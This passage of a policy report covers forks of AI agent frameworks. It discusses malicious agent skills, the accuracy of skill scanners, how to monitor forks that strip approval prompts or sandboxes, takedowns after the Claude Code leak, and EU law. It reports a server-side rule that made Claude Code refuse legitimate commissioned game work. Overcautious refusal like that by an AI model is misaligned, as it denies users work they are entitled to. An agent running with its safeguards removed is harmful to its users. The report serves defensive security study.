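| All forks | 68,879 | 26 | 689 | 3.6% |
| Forks of mining programs only | 13,964 | 24 | 139 | 15% |
| Forks with activity after creation | About 6,700 | 26 | 66 | 28% |
| Forks with changes of their own | At most about 3,300 | 26 | At most 33 | About 44% or more |

A filter that checked only changed code could miss the 12 forks with malware in their releases, so it would also have to check releases. Fork Sentry already gets much of the benefit of such a filter, because it has nothing to analyse in an unchanged fork with no release files.

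The base rate can also change quickly. Li and colleagues report that an early audit of ClawHub, during an attack called ClawHavoc, found that 341 of 2,857 skills, or 12%, were malicious. At that rate, 93% of the same detector's alerts would be right. A study by Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, and at that rate only about 14% of the alerts would be right. A scanner that works well during an attack could therefore give its reviewers mostly false alerts in a quieter month. Nobody seems to have measured the base rate for forks of agent frameworks.

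### How accurate skill scanners are

Real scanners for agent skills are much less accurate than the detector in this example. *SkillScreen* (2026) tested language models as judges of whether a skill was malicious. When set to catch 99% of the malicious skills, every judge also flagged at least 87% of the harmless ones. The paper's own specialised model raised fewer false alarms.

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared six scanners, including four that public registries use, on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026) used about 4,000 of each kind, and *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) used 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills.

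| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | 7.4% | 0% | Yang and colleagues |
| Cisco's scanner, rules only | 36.1% | 12.0% | Yang and colleagues |
| Cisco's scanner with the model Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% | Yang and colleagues |
| Cisco's scanner with a language model | 85% | 67% | *The Devil Wears Markdown* |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | Yang and colleagues |
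| Sentry's scanner, full mode | 98.4% | 23% | *MalSkillBench* |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | *MalSkillBench* |

Skill-vetter, a set of instructions for a coding agent, had the best balance, but none of the registries in the study uses it. Its false-positive rate was still more than 150 times the 0.04% needed in the cryptocurrency example. VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus engines, came much closer to 0.04% but missed almost four in five malicious skills. With the same accuracy on the cryptocurrency forks, it would find about 6 of the 26 malicious ones and raise about 69 false alarms.

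The two studies of Cisco's scanner with a language model got very different results, although both used the scanner's own verdict of safe or unsafe. The difference probably comes from the skills and models the studies chose, so a good result on one collection of skills may not hold for another. *SkillGate* (2026) used a more realistic mix, in which 9.1% of skills were malicious. Even at their best settings, two existing scanners without a language model flagged 17.4% and 50.4% of the harmless skills.

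A high share of correct alerts in a test can also mislead, because malicious skills may be much rarer in practice. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) presents a method that, on average, caught 95.2% of malicious skills and was right about 80.2% of the skills it flagged. Together with the method's overall accuracy, these averages imply that about half the test skills were malicious and that the method flagged roughly a quarter of the harmless ones. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc and Paz, 2026), a dataset of 67,453 skills, ClawHub's automated process had judged only 206 (0.3%) malicious. At that base rate, with the same error rates, about 1% of the method's alerts would be right.

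Language models help most in detecting attacks written in ordinary prose. In one of the collections that Yang and colleagues used, the attacks are mainly in plain language. Cisco's scanner caught 7.5% of them with rules alone and 96.8% with Qwen3.6. This matters for forks of skills, where most of the security-sensitive text that people add is in instructions or documentation.

How a language model affects false alarms depends on the scanner's design. In Cisco's scanner, the model can add warnings but can't remove those the rules produce, so it can only add false alarms. NVIDIA's skillspector has a model review every warning. With Qwen3.6, this review cut the share of harmless skills flagged from 17.3% to 7.0%, but with GPT-5.4 the share rose to 22.2%.

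Yang and colleagues also found that 36% of the false scanner warnings they analysed concerned access to passwords or local data, which was usually part of the skill's normal work. For instance, one scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its access key to the service that issued it. *Context Matters* (2026) argues that scanners should read the repository around a skill, which might prevent some of these mistakes.

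Many missed attacks also came from poor judgement about a skill's purpose. Across three models, skill-vetter missed malicious skills 177 times, and in 151 of those cases the model had detected the threat but dismissed it. The researchers rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address these errors, which improved its results in eight of nine tests. Stronger models might do better, though a more expensive model didn't always help in these tests. With GPT-5.4, skill-vetter caught slightly more malicious skills than with Qwen3.6 but flagged 30.8% of the harmless ones.

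Running the scanners costs much less than checking their alerts. At the study's prices, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 could scan all 68,096 skills listed on ClawHub in July 2026 for about $79. If it wrongly flagged 6.3% of them, people would have to review about 4,300 false alarms.

ClawHub's users already see many warnings. Yang and colleagues collected skillspector's reports on 84,560 ClawHub skills, and the reports advised against installing 45.8% of them. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three of the site's scanners on 61,990 skills and found that their results differed on 23,702. Two people then judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The most sensitive scanner had flagged about 61% of the skills they thought needed human review. Of the skills that no scanner had flagged, about 24% needed review. These estimates apply to a pool of 276 skills, and "needed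 review" includes privacy problems and other concerns that fall short of malware.

Scanners detect different things, so combining them isn't a simple solution. In the data from Koc and Paz, VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills judged malicious, while skillspector flagged only 14. But skillspector flagged three-quarters of the 25,504 skills judged suspicious. A registry that blocked only the skills both scanners flagged would miss most of the malicious ones, while one that blocked every skill flagged by either would block thousands that may be harmless.

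### Looking for a missing safety feature

A scanner can find malware by examining the fork alone, but detecting a deleted approval prompt requires comparing the fork with the upstream code.

Monitoring also has to allow for legitimate changes, such as replacing the approval prompts with a container. Rules in prose are harder to compare than settings, because a fork's owner can reword a rule without changing its meaning. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 11.5% of adaptations added or maintained a translation. A line-by-line comparison could show every sentence of a translated skill as deleted, even if all its safety rules were still there in Chinese.

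Commit messages in the same sample often misdescribed the edits. About 76% of the sets of messages stated a practical goal, such as supporting another platform, but such goals were almost equally common for every kind of change, so they did little to indicate which kind a developer had made.

A monitor for OpenClaw could start from a fixed list of safety features and record how each one works in every upstream release. For each changed fork, it would find the upstream version that the fork branched from and compare the two.

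| Safety feature | What the monitor would compare | Harmless change that could look like a removal |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | The default approval mode | Every command now runs in a container |
| Sandbox | The default setting and what the sandbox can reach | A different isolation program replaces it |
| Install check | Whether installation stops after a critical warning or a failed scan | The fork can no longer install outside skills |
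| Blocked folders | The entries on the list and the code that enforces it | The list has moved to another file |
| Network authentication | Whether the gateway can open to a network without it | The fork has no network access |
| Rules in skills | Sentences that require or forbid an action | A translation or a clearer wording |

The monitor would need a label for features it couldn't assess, in addition to labels such as "loosened" and "replaced". Xiong and Zhang recommend that registries keep unreadable skills in a separate category instead of treating them as clean, and a monitor should do the same with forks whose code it can't interpret.

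Someone would have to maintain the list, because OpenClaw's defaults change between releases. Baltes and colleagues maintain a similar list for six coding tools, including Claude Code and Codex. Its 358 rules specify where each tool keeps its settings and instructions, and every rule has a source and the date they last checked it. A program checks 438 pages of vendor documentation each week and reports any changes. In 100 repositories, the rules found 383 of 386 relevant files. However, the rules only locate files, and a monitor would also have to judge whether a change made the agent less safe.

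An ordinary program can compare default settings. A language model would be more useful for code and prose. It could read the old and new versions and answer a narrow question, such as whether the agent must still ask before deleting a file. This is probably easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar skill is malicious, because the model has the original for comparison. No published test seems to have measured how well models do this, and the skill scanners' mistakes are a reason for caution. One scanner found an instruction to move to the next stage of a task without asking, and wrongly treated it as an attempt to bypass permissions.

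For the most important features, the monitor could run both the upstream program and the fork. It could place a dummy password in a blocked folder on a test machine and try to open that folder from each program's sandbox. If the upstream program blocks access and the fork allows it, that is much better evidence that the fork removed the restriction than a deleted line of code. Testing thousands of forks this way would be slow and could set off malware, so the monitor should compare code first and run these tests only on strongly isolated machines.

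### Four places to watch from

Even a perfect comparison of public code would miss private copies and show little about how people use a fork. Registries, internet scans and the companies that serve models can each provide some of this missing information.

| Place | What monitoring there can find | What it misses | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code host | Changes in public forks, release files, and accounts that seem to belong together | Copies on other hosts or on people's own computers | GitHub; security companies in occasional searches |
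| Package or skill registry | The exact files that people install, and new versions of them | Anything people download directly from a code host | ClawHub, skillmd.com and skills.sh; Socket for npm |
| Internet scan | Agents that answer connections from outside, and sometimes their version | Agents that accept only local connections | Scanning services such as Shodan and Censys |
| Company serving the model | Requests from the agent, including many of its commands and their results | Agents that use a local model or another company's | Model providers, for their own services |

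GitHub is in the best position to monitor public forks. Cao and Dolan-Gavitt point out that it wouldn't face the request limits that slow outside researchers, and could use email and IP addresses to link an attacker's accounts. In 2022 they found that GitHub didn't scan release files for malware and recommended that it start. GitHub could also check forks for missing safety features, but it would need a list of those features for each framework, and the framework's developers are better placed to write it.

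Registries can check a skill before people install it, but not all do. According to Yang and colleagues, ClawHub runs skillspector, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard and its own rules, while skills.sh uses services from Gen Digital, Snyk and Socket. SkillsMP, which indexes more than four million skill files, runs no scanner. Even a good registry scanner can't protect someone who copies a skill from a fork on GitHub.

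Internet scans find running programs, so they can detect an agent whose code was never public. Scans have reportedly found more than 500,000 reachable OpenClaw installations. But OpenClaw accepts only local connections by default, so scans mostly find installations whose owners changed that setting. A fork that answers connections the same way as the upstream would also be hard to tell apart from it.

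The company that serves the model also receives requests from private forks. If a private fork starts searching for passwords on other computers, the commands and results may pass through the company's servers. But the company can't inspect the fork's code, and the requests may not show that an approval prompt is missing, because the user's approval normally happens outside the model.

Suppose someone deletes the install check from a fork of OpenClaw and runs it on a laptop with a local model and the default network settings. GitHub could find the change if the owner uploads it, but none of the four would find it if the owner keeps it on the laptop.

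### Access to the data

Outside researchers depend on data that GitHub and other companies can restrict. GitHub, for example, limits how many requests each account can make per hour, so Fork Sentry downloaded whole forks instead of requesting details one by one. When it reached the limit, it tried again an hour later.

If an account could make 5,000 requests an hour, comparing one branch in each of OpenClaw's 87,800 forks would take nearly 18 hours. If inactive forks are as common as in Wu and colleagues' sample, removing them first could reduce that to less than two hours. A daily check therefore looks possible for one framework, but checking every branch in the forks of many frameworks would take much longer.

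A monitor could use GitHub's public feed of recent events to decide which forks to check again, but the feed has become less useful. GitHub's *Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API* (2024) announced that from 30 January 2025 the feed would go back 30 days instead of 90. GitHub (2025) then removed some fields from the feed, starting on 7 October of that year, although researchers can still get them through separate requests. These fields contained the details of individual commits, according to Harness, which sells software for tracking developers' work. Harness later had to fill in commits that its product had missed between October 2025 and 5 January 2026.

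GH Archive, the public log that Andreina and colleagues used to recover overwritten versions of forks, has also become less complete. Vargas and Nesbit (2026), in *How much should you trust your OSS data?*, estimate that it has recorded only about half of GitHub's events since 2025, and perhaps as few as 20% of some kinds in 2026. They suspect GitHub's growth and the spread of automated tools are partly responsible, because the program that collects the events can't keep up within GitHub's limits. Anyone who used the archive to measure how quickly OpenClaw's forks adopt fixes could miss many updates.

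OSSInsight, which published the March comparison of OpenClaw and its rewrites, shut down on 4 December 2026. It announced that the site would become a read-only archive and the dataset would be available to download, but that its API would stop. The old fork counts should remain available, but researchers will need another source for new ones.

During Xiong and Zhang's study of ClawHub, the public repository of skill files became inaccessible between March and June, and the site stopped providing the text of users' comments. Xiong and Zhang had saved a copy of the repository on 20 March, so they could still check the scanners against the original files of some skills.

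## What can be done once a dangerous fork is found

Anyone who wants a dangerous fork removed has to convince its owner, the site that hosts it or a court. GitHub removed some of the forks that Cao and Dolan-Gavitt found, but those contained malware, which GitHub's rules forbid. A fork that only removes the agent's approval prompts usually breaks no rule.

### The Claude Code leak

The best-known attempt to remove copies of an agent framework followed the leak of Claude Code on 31 March 2026. Claude Code isn't open source, and Anthropic publishes it on npm in a compressed form that people find hard to read. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) explains that version 2.1.88 also included a source map, a debugging file that links compressed code to the original. This one pointed to a publicly downloadable archive of the original code in Anthropic's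 cloud storage. The build tool Anthropic used generates source maps by default, and nobody had excluded this one from the release.

The archive held about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of code, including roughly 40 tools with their permission checks, but no model. The original code has comments and meaningful names, which make it much easier to understand and adapt than the compressed program, though some developers thought the leak did little damage because anyone could already study that program. Copies appeared on GitHub within hours.

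Anthropic sent GitHub a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that shields websites from liability for their users' copyright infringements if they follow a set removal procedure. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Anthropic narrowed the request within hours to one repository and 96 forks, so the others could be restored. Jenkins' title and heise online's *Claude Code Leak* both treat the 8,100 repositories as separate requests, whereas APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, a repost of PCMag's report, quotes GitHub's own description of an "entire network of 8.1K repositories".

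The 97 repositories on the final list were 1.2% of those GitHub had disabled. Many of the others were legitimate forks of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that one disabled fork contained no leaked code, and that Anthropic's Boris Cherny called the wide takedown unintentional.

### How one notice can disable thousands of forks

GitHub treats a repository and all its linked forks as one network. Until 2014 it automatically disabled every fork when it disabled the parent. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* announced the end of that practice, because forks can differ in important ways from the original. Copyright owners would have to investigate each fork and name it in the notice.

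GitHub's *Guide to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* describes two exceptions. If people are still forking a repository and the complainant has named every existing fork, GitHub also disables any forks created before it processes the notice. If the fork network has more than 100 repositories, GitHub may disable all of them, provided the complainant swears that they have reviewed a representative number of forks and believe that all or most infringe to the same extent as the parent. The guide doesn't specify how many forks count as representative, and GitHub doesn't investigate the forks itself.

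Anthropic had used both exceptions a year before the leak, in notices about files that had once been in its Claude Code repository. In March 2025, GitHub applied one notice to a network of 438 repositories because of the network's size (GitHub, 2025). It applied another to 15 repositories because Anthropic had listed all the known forks.

Someone whose fork is removed by mistake can send a counter-notice. GitHub then restores the fork unless the complainant shows within 10 to 14 days that they have gone to court. The owners of the harmless Claude Code forks got them back sooner only because Anthropic retracted most of its request.

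One notice often affects many repositories. Jenkins reports that GitHub received 2,661 takedown notices in 2025, which affected about 47,000 repositories, an average of about 18 per notice. A single notice in November 2026 affected 102,000, more than twice that total. Van der Sar's *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub* describes the complaint, which concerned four files in a program that unlocks paid features of Wand, an app for modifying games. The complainant also stated that all or most of the forks were infringing, and GitHub applied the notice to the entire network.

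Wand-Enhancer's network was probably so large because its instructions told users to build the program in their own fork. Some versions of NanoClaw's instructions also tell users to fork the project and then have a coding agent customise it. A similar notice against NanoClaw's network could therefore disable thousands of personal assistants, many of them different from the original, because of one file that the complainant found in a sample.

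The Wand-Enhancer takedown also kept some forks offline for longer than the original. The developer deleted the four files, and the main repository was soon back online with about 1,100 forks, apparently new ones, while at least some of the older forks remained disabled.

A takedown may need repeating even when it covers thousands of repositories. GeekRadar's *Why one GTA VI takedown on GitHub covered 3,007 repositories* (2026) describes a 24 November notice from the game publisher Take-Two against an unofficial attempt to run Grand Theft Auto VI on PCs. By 2 December, GitHub had acted on a further notice and disabled two more projects and about 6,100 forks, according to 松本's *『GTA6』無断でのPC移植を巡りテイクツーが新たなDMCA削除要請* (2026).

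### The rewrite that stayed online

While Anthropic was trying to remove exact copies, a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite Claude Code's core in Python overnight. Jin published the result as claw-code, which soon had more than 100,000 stars. Jenkins and heise online both call it the fastest-growing repository in GitHub's history. According to legost.in's *Claw Code*, it had 109,963 forks by 7 June, more than OpenClaw had in November.

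Many of these forks may have been made out of curiosity rather than for use. By June the project had moved to the programming language Rust, and legost.in found that its introductory page consisted mostly of banners and links to other projects. But anyone could get a version of Claude Code's design without looking for the leaked files. UltraWorkers' *Claw Code*, the introductory page in one copy of the repository, offers the code under the MIT licence and disclaims both ownership of Anthropic's source and any connection with the company.

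Lawyers and journalists disagree about whether Anthropic could have had claw-code removed. In *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction*, Ball (2026) argues that copyright protects code only as written. On this view, someone can study a program and write another that does the same things, unless a patent covers the function. Jenkins is less sure, because a programmer can infringe copyright without copying any line exactly, and claw-code might count as an adaptation of Claude Code.

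Companies that want to copy a program's functions without infringing its copyright often use two teams. One studies the original and writes a description, and the other writes new code from the description alone. Jin worked too quickly to separate the work this way, and no court has decided whether handing the job to an AI model is an adequate substitute. Courts would also have to consider how much of Claude Code is protected by copyright, since Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of it and US copyright requires a human author.

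Exact copies also survived. *The Claude Source Code Leak* (The Innovation Attorney, 2026) reports that people shared the code on decentralised platforms, where no single takedown could remove it. Criminals exploited interest in the missing files by using them as bait for the malware that Trend Micro found.

Anthropic was better placed to get copies of its code removed than most framework developers would be. It owned the code, had not licensed anyone to copy it, and got GitHub to act within about a day. The takedown didn't stop the design from spreading. It probably made exact copies harder to find on GitHub, although nobody seems to have measured by how much.

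### Why copyright rarely fits an open framework

OpenClaw's developers couldn't send the same kind of notice about an unsafe fork. OpenClaw's MIT licence allows modified copies, so deleting the install check or the list of blocked folders doesn't infringe copyright. A DMCA notice includes a statement under penalty of perjury, and a maintainer who knew the licence allowed the copy couldn't honestly make that statement.

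A fork's owner who leaves out the copyright notice and licence text infringes copyright, but could make the fork lawful again by restoring those few lines. Doing so would not make the fork any safer.

The DMCA also bans tools for getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, and the Wand-Enhancer complaint relied partly on that ban. The ban doesn't apply to deleting an approval prompt either, because the prompt controls what an agent does to its user's computer, not access to a copyrighted work. GitHub has technical and legal experts examine these claims, and if they can't tell whether a claim is valid, GitHub leaves the code up.

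OpenClaw's developers could put new releases under a licence that forbids removing safety features. People could still fork the last version under the old licence, and many developers would avoid the new releases because they would no longer count as open source. Some people might also drop the restriction when they republished the code, as Laufer and colleagues found had happened with the licence for Google's earlier Gemma models. Google would have to find such a change before it could object.

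### Names, malware and registries

Upstream developers have more power over a fork that pretends to be the official project. On 19 February 2026, within weeks of ZeroClaw's launch, its developers warned users that a fork called openagen/zeroclaw was impersonating them. The addresses zeroclaw.org and zeroclaw.net both led to this fork. The developers told users not to trust its downloads or fundraising, and promised to list unauthorised forks in a file called TRADEMARK.md.

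"Unauthorised" here can only refer to the name. ZeroClaw's code is available under the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, so nobody needs permission to fork it. Apache 2.0 explicitly excludes the right to use the project's trademarks, so a fork's owner who calls the product ZeroClaw may break trademark law while obeying the licence.

In its separate process for trademark complaints, GitHub asks for the trademark's registration number and an explanation of how the account could confuse people. Registration usually takes many months, so a project that is a few weeks old is unlikely to have a registered trademark. Its developers can instead rely on GitHub's rule against deceptively similar account names and posing as another organisation. This rule doesn't ban every similar name, and GitHub considers the context.

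A successful complaint about a name may leave the software unchanged. Steinberger renamed his project because Anthropic objected to the name Clawdbot, and the agent worked as before. The owner of an unsafe fork could also respond to a complaint by changing only the name.

GitHub's rules are stricter for malware. GitHub forbids using the site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as by delivering malicious programs or running the servers that control them. This ban clearly covers the FakeGit and TrojanPony repositories. But GitHub allows dual-use software, which can serve both attack and defence, and material for research into malware and vulnerabilities.

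Under these rules, GitHub would have had little reason to remove a security-testing tool like CyberStrikeAI, whose public version disappeared only because ThreatBook withdrew it. The rules apply even less to a fork of OpenClaw without approval prompts, because many people want an assistant that doesn't interrupt them. OpenClaw itself has run commands without prompts by default since April.

Package and skill registries can remove the packaged version of a dangerous fork, which is the one most people would install, as npm did with the malicious versions of axios. This doesn't delete the fork from computers that already have it, or its source code from GitHub.

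| Ground for removal | Forks it fits | Why an unsafe fork may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Copies of closed code, or open code without its licence text | A permissive licence allows the change |
| Trademark or impersonation | Forks that pose as the official project | The owner can choose another name |
| Rules against malware | Forks that deliver malware or support an attack | The software also has a lawful use |
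| Registry rules | Packages and skills that people install from the registry | The source stays online elsewhere |

These grounds cover most forks that deceive their users. They rarely apply to a fork whose owner openly says it has fewer safeguards, though its users can at least find out what they are installing.

### What the law asks of someone who changes a framework

In the European Union, a person who modifies and republishes an agent framework may have duties under the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. Both laws apply mainly to businesses and place few duties on hobbyists.

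The AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems released under a free and open-source licence unless they are for prohibited purposes, are for uses that the Act classes as high-risk, or are subject to its transparency requirements, as systems that talk to people are. It is debatable whether a framework without a model is an AI system at all, because the Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer outputs from inputs. Once someone connects a model, the combination almost certainly qualifies.

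If a developer forks OpenClaw and turns it into a product that ranks job applicants, the EU AI Act's open-source exemption no longer applies, because recruitment is a high-risk use. The Act treats anyone who changes a system's purpose in this way as its provider, with duties that include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. OpenClaw's developers wouldn't take on those duties just because the product uses their code. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for most such systems.

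The transparency duty could affect ordinary assistants. A provider must design a system that deals directly with people so that they know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. If an assistant writes to its user's brother or landlord, that person may not realise that an AI wrote the message. A fork's owner who deletes a notice saying so could therefore breach the Act, even if the fork is free.

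The Act also has rules for general-purpose models, but changing a framework doesn't change the model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who does modify a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so these rules place almost no duties on people who produce uncensored models, unless they put the models into a regulated product.

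The Cyber Resilience Act fits the problems of forks more closely because it covers software generally. Its main duties fall on manufacturers. A company counts as a manufacturer if it markets software under its own name as part of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing. Tencent would be one if it offered QClaw in the EU. Anyone who substantially changes a product and then supplies it commercially also becomes its manufacturer. A change is substantial if it affects whether the product meets the Act's security requirements, so removing a sandbox from a commercial edition could well count.

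A manufacturer has to assess the product's security risks, ship it with a secure default configuration, and fix vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. It also has to keep a list of the product's components. If the company finds a flaw in an open-source component, it must tell that component's maintainers and share the code for any fix it has written. The Act doesn't require upstream maintainers to notify each fork, although the long delays with Neovim and the cryptocurrencies were in that direction, from upstream to fork.

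The Act places lighter duties on open-source software stewards, which are organisations that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use but aren't its manufacturers. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy that encourages people to share information about vulnerabilities, and they must cooperate with the authorities, but they can't be fined for breaching the Act. A foundation that maintains a framework would probably be a steward, while an individual who publishes a fork without making money from it is neither a steward nor a manufacturer.

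| Date | Duties that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act: providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act: telling people that they are dealing with an AI |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: manufacturers report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: security requirements and most other duties, including those of stewards |

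A manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. The Act will probably affect the makers of vendor editions first. Most of it will not apply to an anonymous fork on GitHub with no company behind it and no sales, even after December 2027.

The main proposals before the US Congress seem to reach frameworks even less. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All are about frontier models and the companies developing them, and none is law. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That might help the victim of a badly modified agent if the agent ran on a frontier model, but a person who forks OpenClaw hasn't developed a model, so the claim would be against the model's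 developer.

### Measures that work without removal

Upstream developers influence forks most through the defaults they choose before anyone copies the code. If forks of frameworks resemble those of skill repositories, at least 95% contain no changes by their owners, so a sandbox that was on by default would also be on in nearly all new forks. People who install a vendor edition would get it too, unless the vendor changed the setting. However, an assistant with a strict sandbox can do less, and some users would switch it off.

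A signed release helps users recognise the official version. The developers sign each file with a secret key, and the installer checks the signature with a matching public key. If someone alters the file, the check fails. The makers of a fake OpenClaw installer couldn't produce a valid signature without stealing the key.

Signatures protect better against impersonation than against unsafe changes, because a signature shows where a file came from, and an official release can still be unsafe. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM had its publishing passwords, and might have been able to sign their versions too if the key had been in the same build system. The upstream project's signature also doesn't help a person who knowingly chooses a fork, because the fork's owner has to sign releases with a different key.

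Owners of outdated forks may only need someone to tell them about a fix. GitHub lists linked forks publicly, so an upstream project could write a program that checks each changed fork for a known flaw and offers its owner the fix as a pull request. For OpenClaw, this might mean contacting about 4,300 owners at most. OpenClaw publishes several advisories a day, and owners who received a message about each one would soon learn to ignore them. A monthly message about serious flaws the program had found in their code would be more useful.

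Such messages could also expose people, because public pull requests titled "fix remote takeover" would show attackers which forks are vulnerable. GitHub could avoid this by notifying owners privately, since it already records which forks belong to which upstream. This seems to be the easiest way to directly shorten the delay before patches reach forks, although it wouldn't reach unlinked copies, and many owners have probably abandoned their forks.

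Instead of removing a project, registries can hold back a new version until a scan has finished, show a warning, or stop automatic updates while a person checks a suspicious change. A developer who is wrongly suspected then loses some time but not the whole project. This matters for any registry that wants to act on alerts from skill scanners, because these scanners often flag harmless skills.

Companies that serve models can set limits that affect even private forks. In February 2026, ZeroClaw told its users that Anthropic's terms allowed logins from Claude subscriptions only in Claude Code and on Claude.ai. Anyone who used such a login in another framework risked losing access. Such a rule is easy to apply because the company doesn't need to find or read a fork's code, but it shuts out careful frameworks along with careless ones.

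A later rule shows that a provider can act quickly but can also easily go too far. *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations* (Parreno, 2026) reports that around 27 October Anthropic began sending Claude Code an instruction from its servers to build original games but not recreate existing ones. Users had no setting to turn it off. Developers complained that it blocked work that clients had commissioned, according to *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026). *Капитуляция Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revised the rule by 6 November.

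Anthropic could introduce and correct this rule within about ten days because it controls the service. It reversed the mistaken takedown of 8,100 repositories even faster. The people affected by the takedown could see that their forks were gone, but a user whose agent declines a task may not know whether the model, the framework or a new instruction caused the refusal. The game rule also came through Claude Code, so another framework using the same model presumably wouldn't have received it. To apply to forks, a limit would have to be part of the model or of the service that answers every request. Even then, it wouldn't affect someone running an open-weight model at home.

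### The case for leaving forks open

People who defend open forking point out that it also produces safer software. TrustClaw's developers could add a sandbox to OpenClaw because its licence allowed changes. Researchers have found many of OpenClaw's flaws by reading and testing its code. If the upstream project loosens a default, as OpenClaw did with approval prompts, a fork can keep the stricter setting. And when developers abandon a framework, only a fork can supply security fixes to its users.

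Security researchers sometimes need an unsafe fork. To test whether a model will carry out an attack, they may have to turn off the prompts that would otherwise stop it, and they need to share the altered program so others can repeat the test. This fork is a research tool on an isolated machine, but it could be dangerous on a computer with someone's passwords. GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) gives a similar reason for allowing dual-use projects, which it calls "broadly beneficial to the security community". GitHub assumes that people publish them with good intentions, but reserves the right to step in when attackers use the site to deliver malware during an attack.

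Critics can reply that attackers benefit from the same openness and often need less from it, since a defender has to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix to every copy, while an attacker needs only one unpatched copy. This difference matters more as open-weight models become better at turning published fixes into working attacks. Thousands of people may look at OpenClaw's code, but most forks never receive the outside review that makes open code safer, and a fork with three users may be read only by its owner.

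This reply is a good argument for getting fixes to forks faster and checking the popular ones, but a weaker one for removing forks, because most of the danger it describes comes from neglected copies whose owners did nothing wrong. CyberStrikeAI was withdrawn late, so attackers could keep using the copies they had, while defenders who relied on the public version lost its updates. The withdrawal did make the tool harder for newcomers to get, which may have deterred some, and the remaining copies will become less useful as they age.

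Removal is easiest to justify for forks that deliver malware or impersonate the official project. Their users haven't agreed to the risk, existing rules apply, and researchers lose little if they can still get samples privately. Speed matters because someone has to find every copy made before the removal. Removing a fork that openly offers fewer safeguards would require new rules and achieve little as long as users can switch off the same safeguards in the original.
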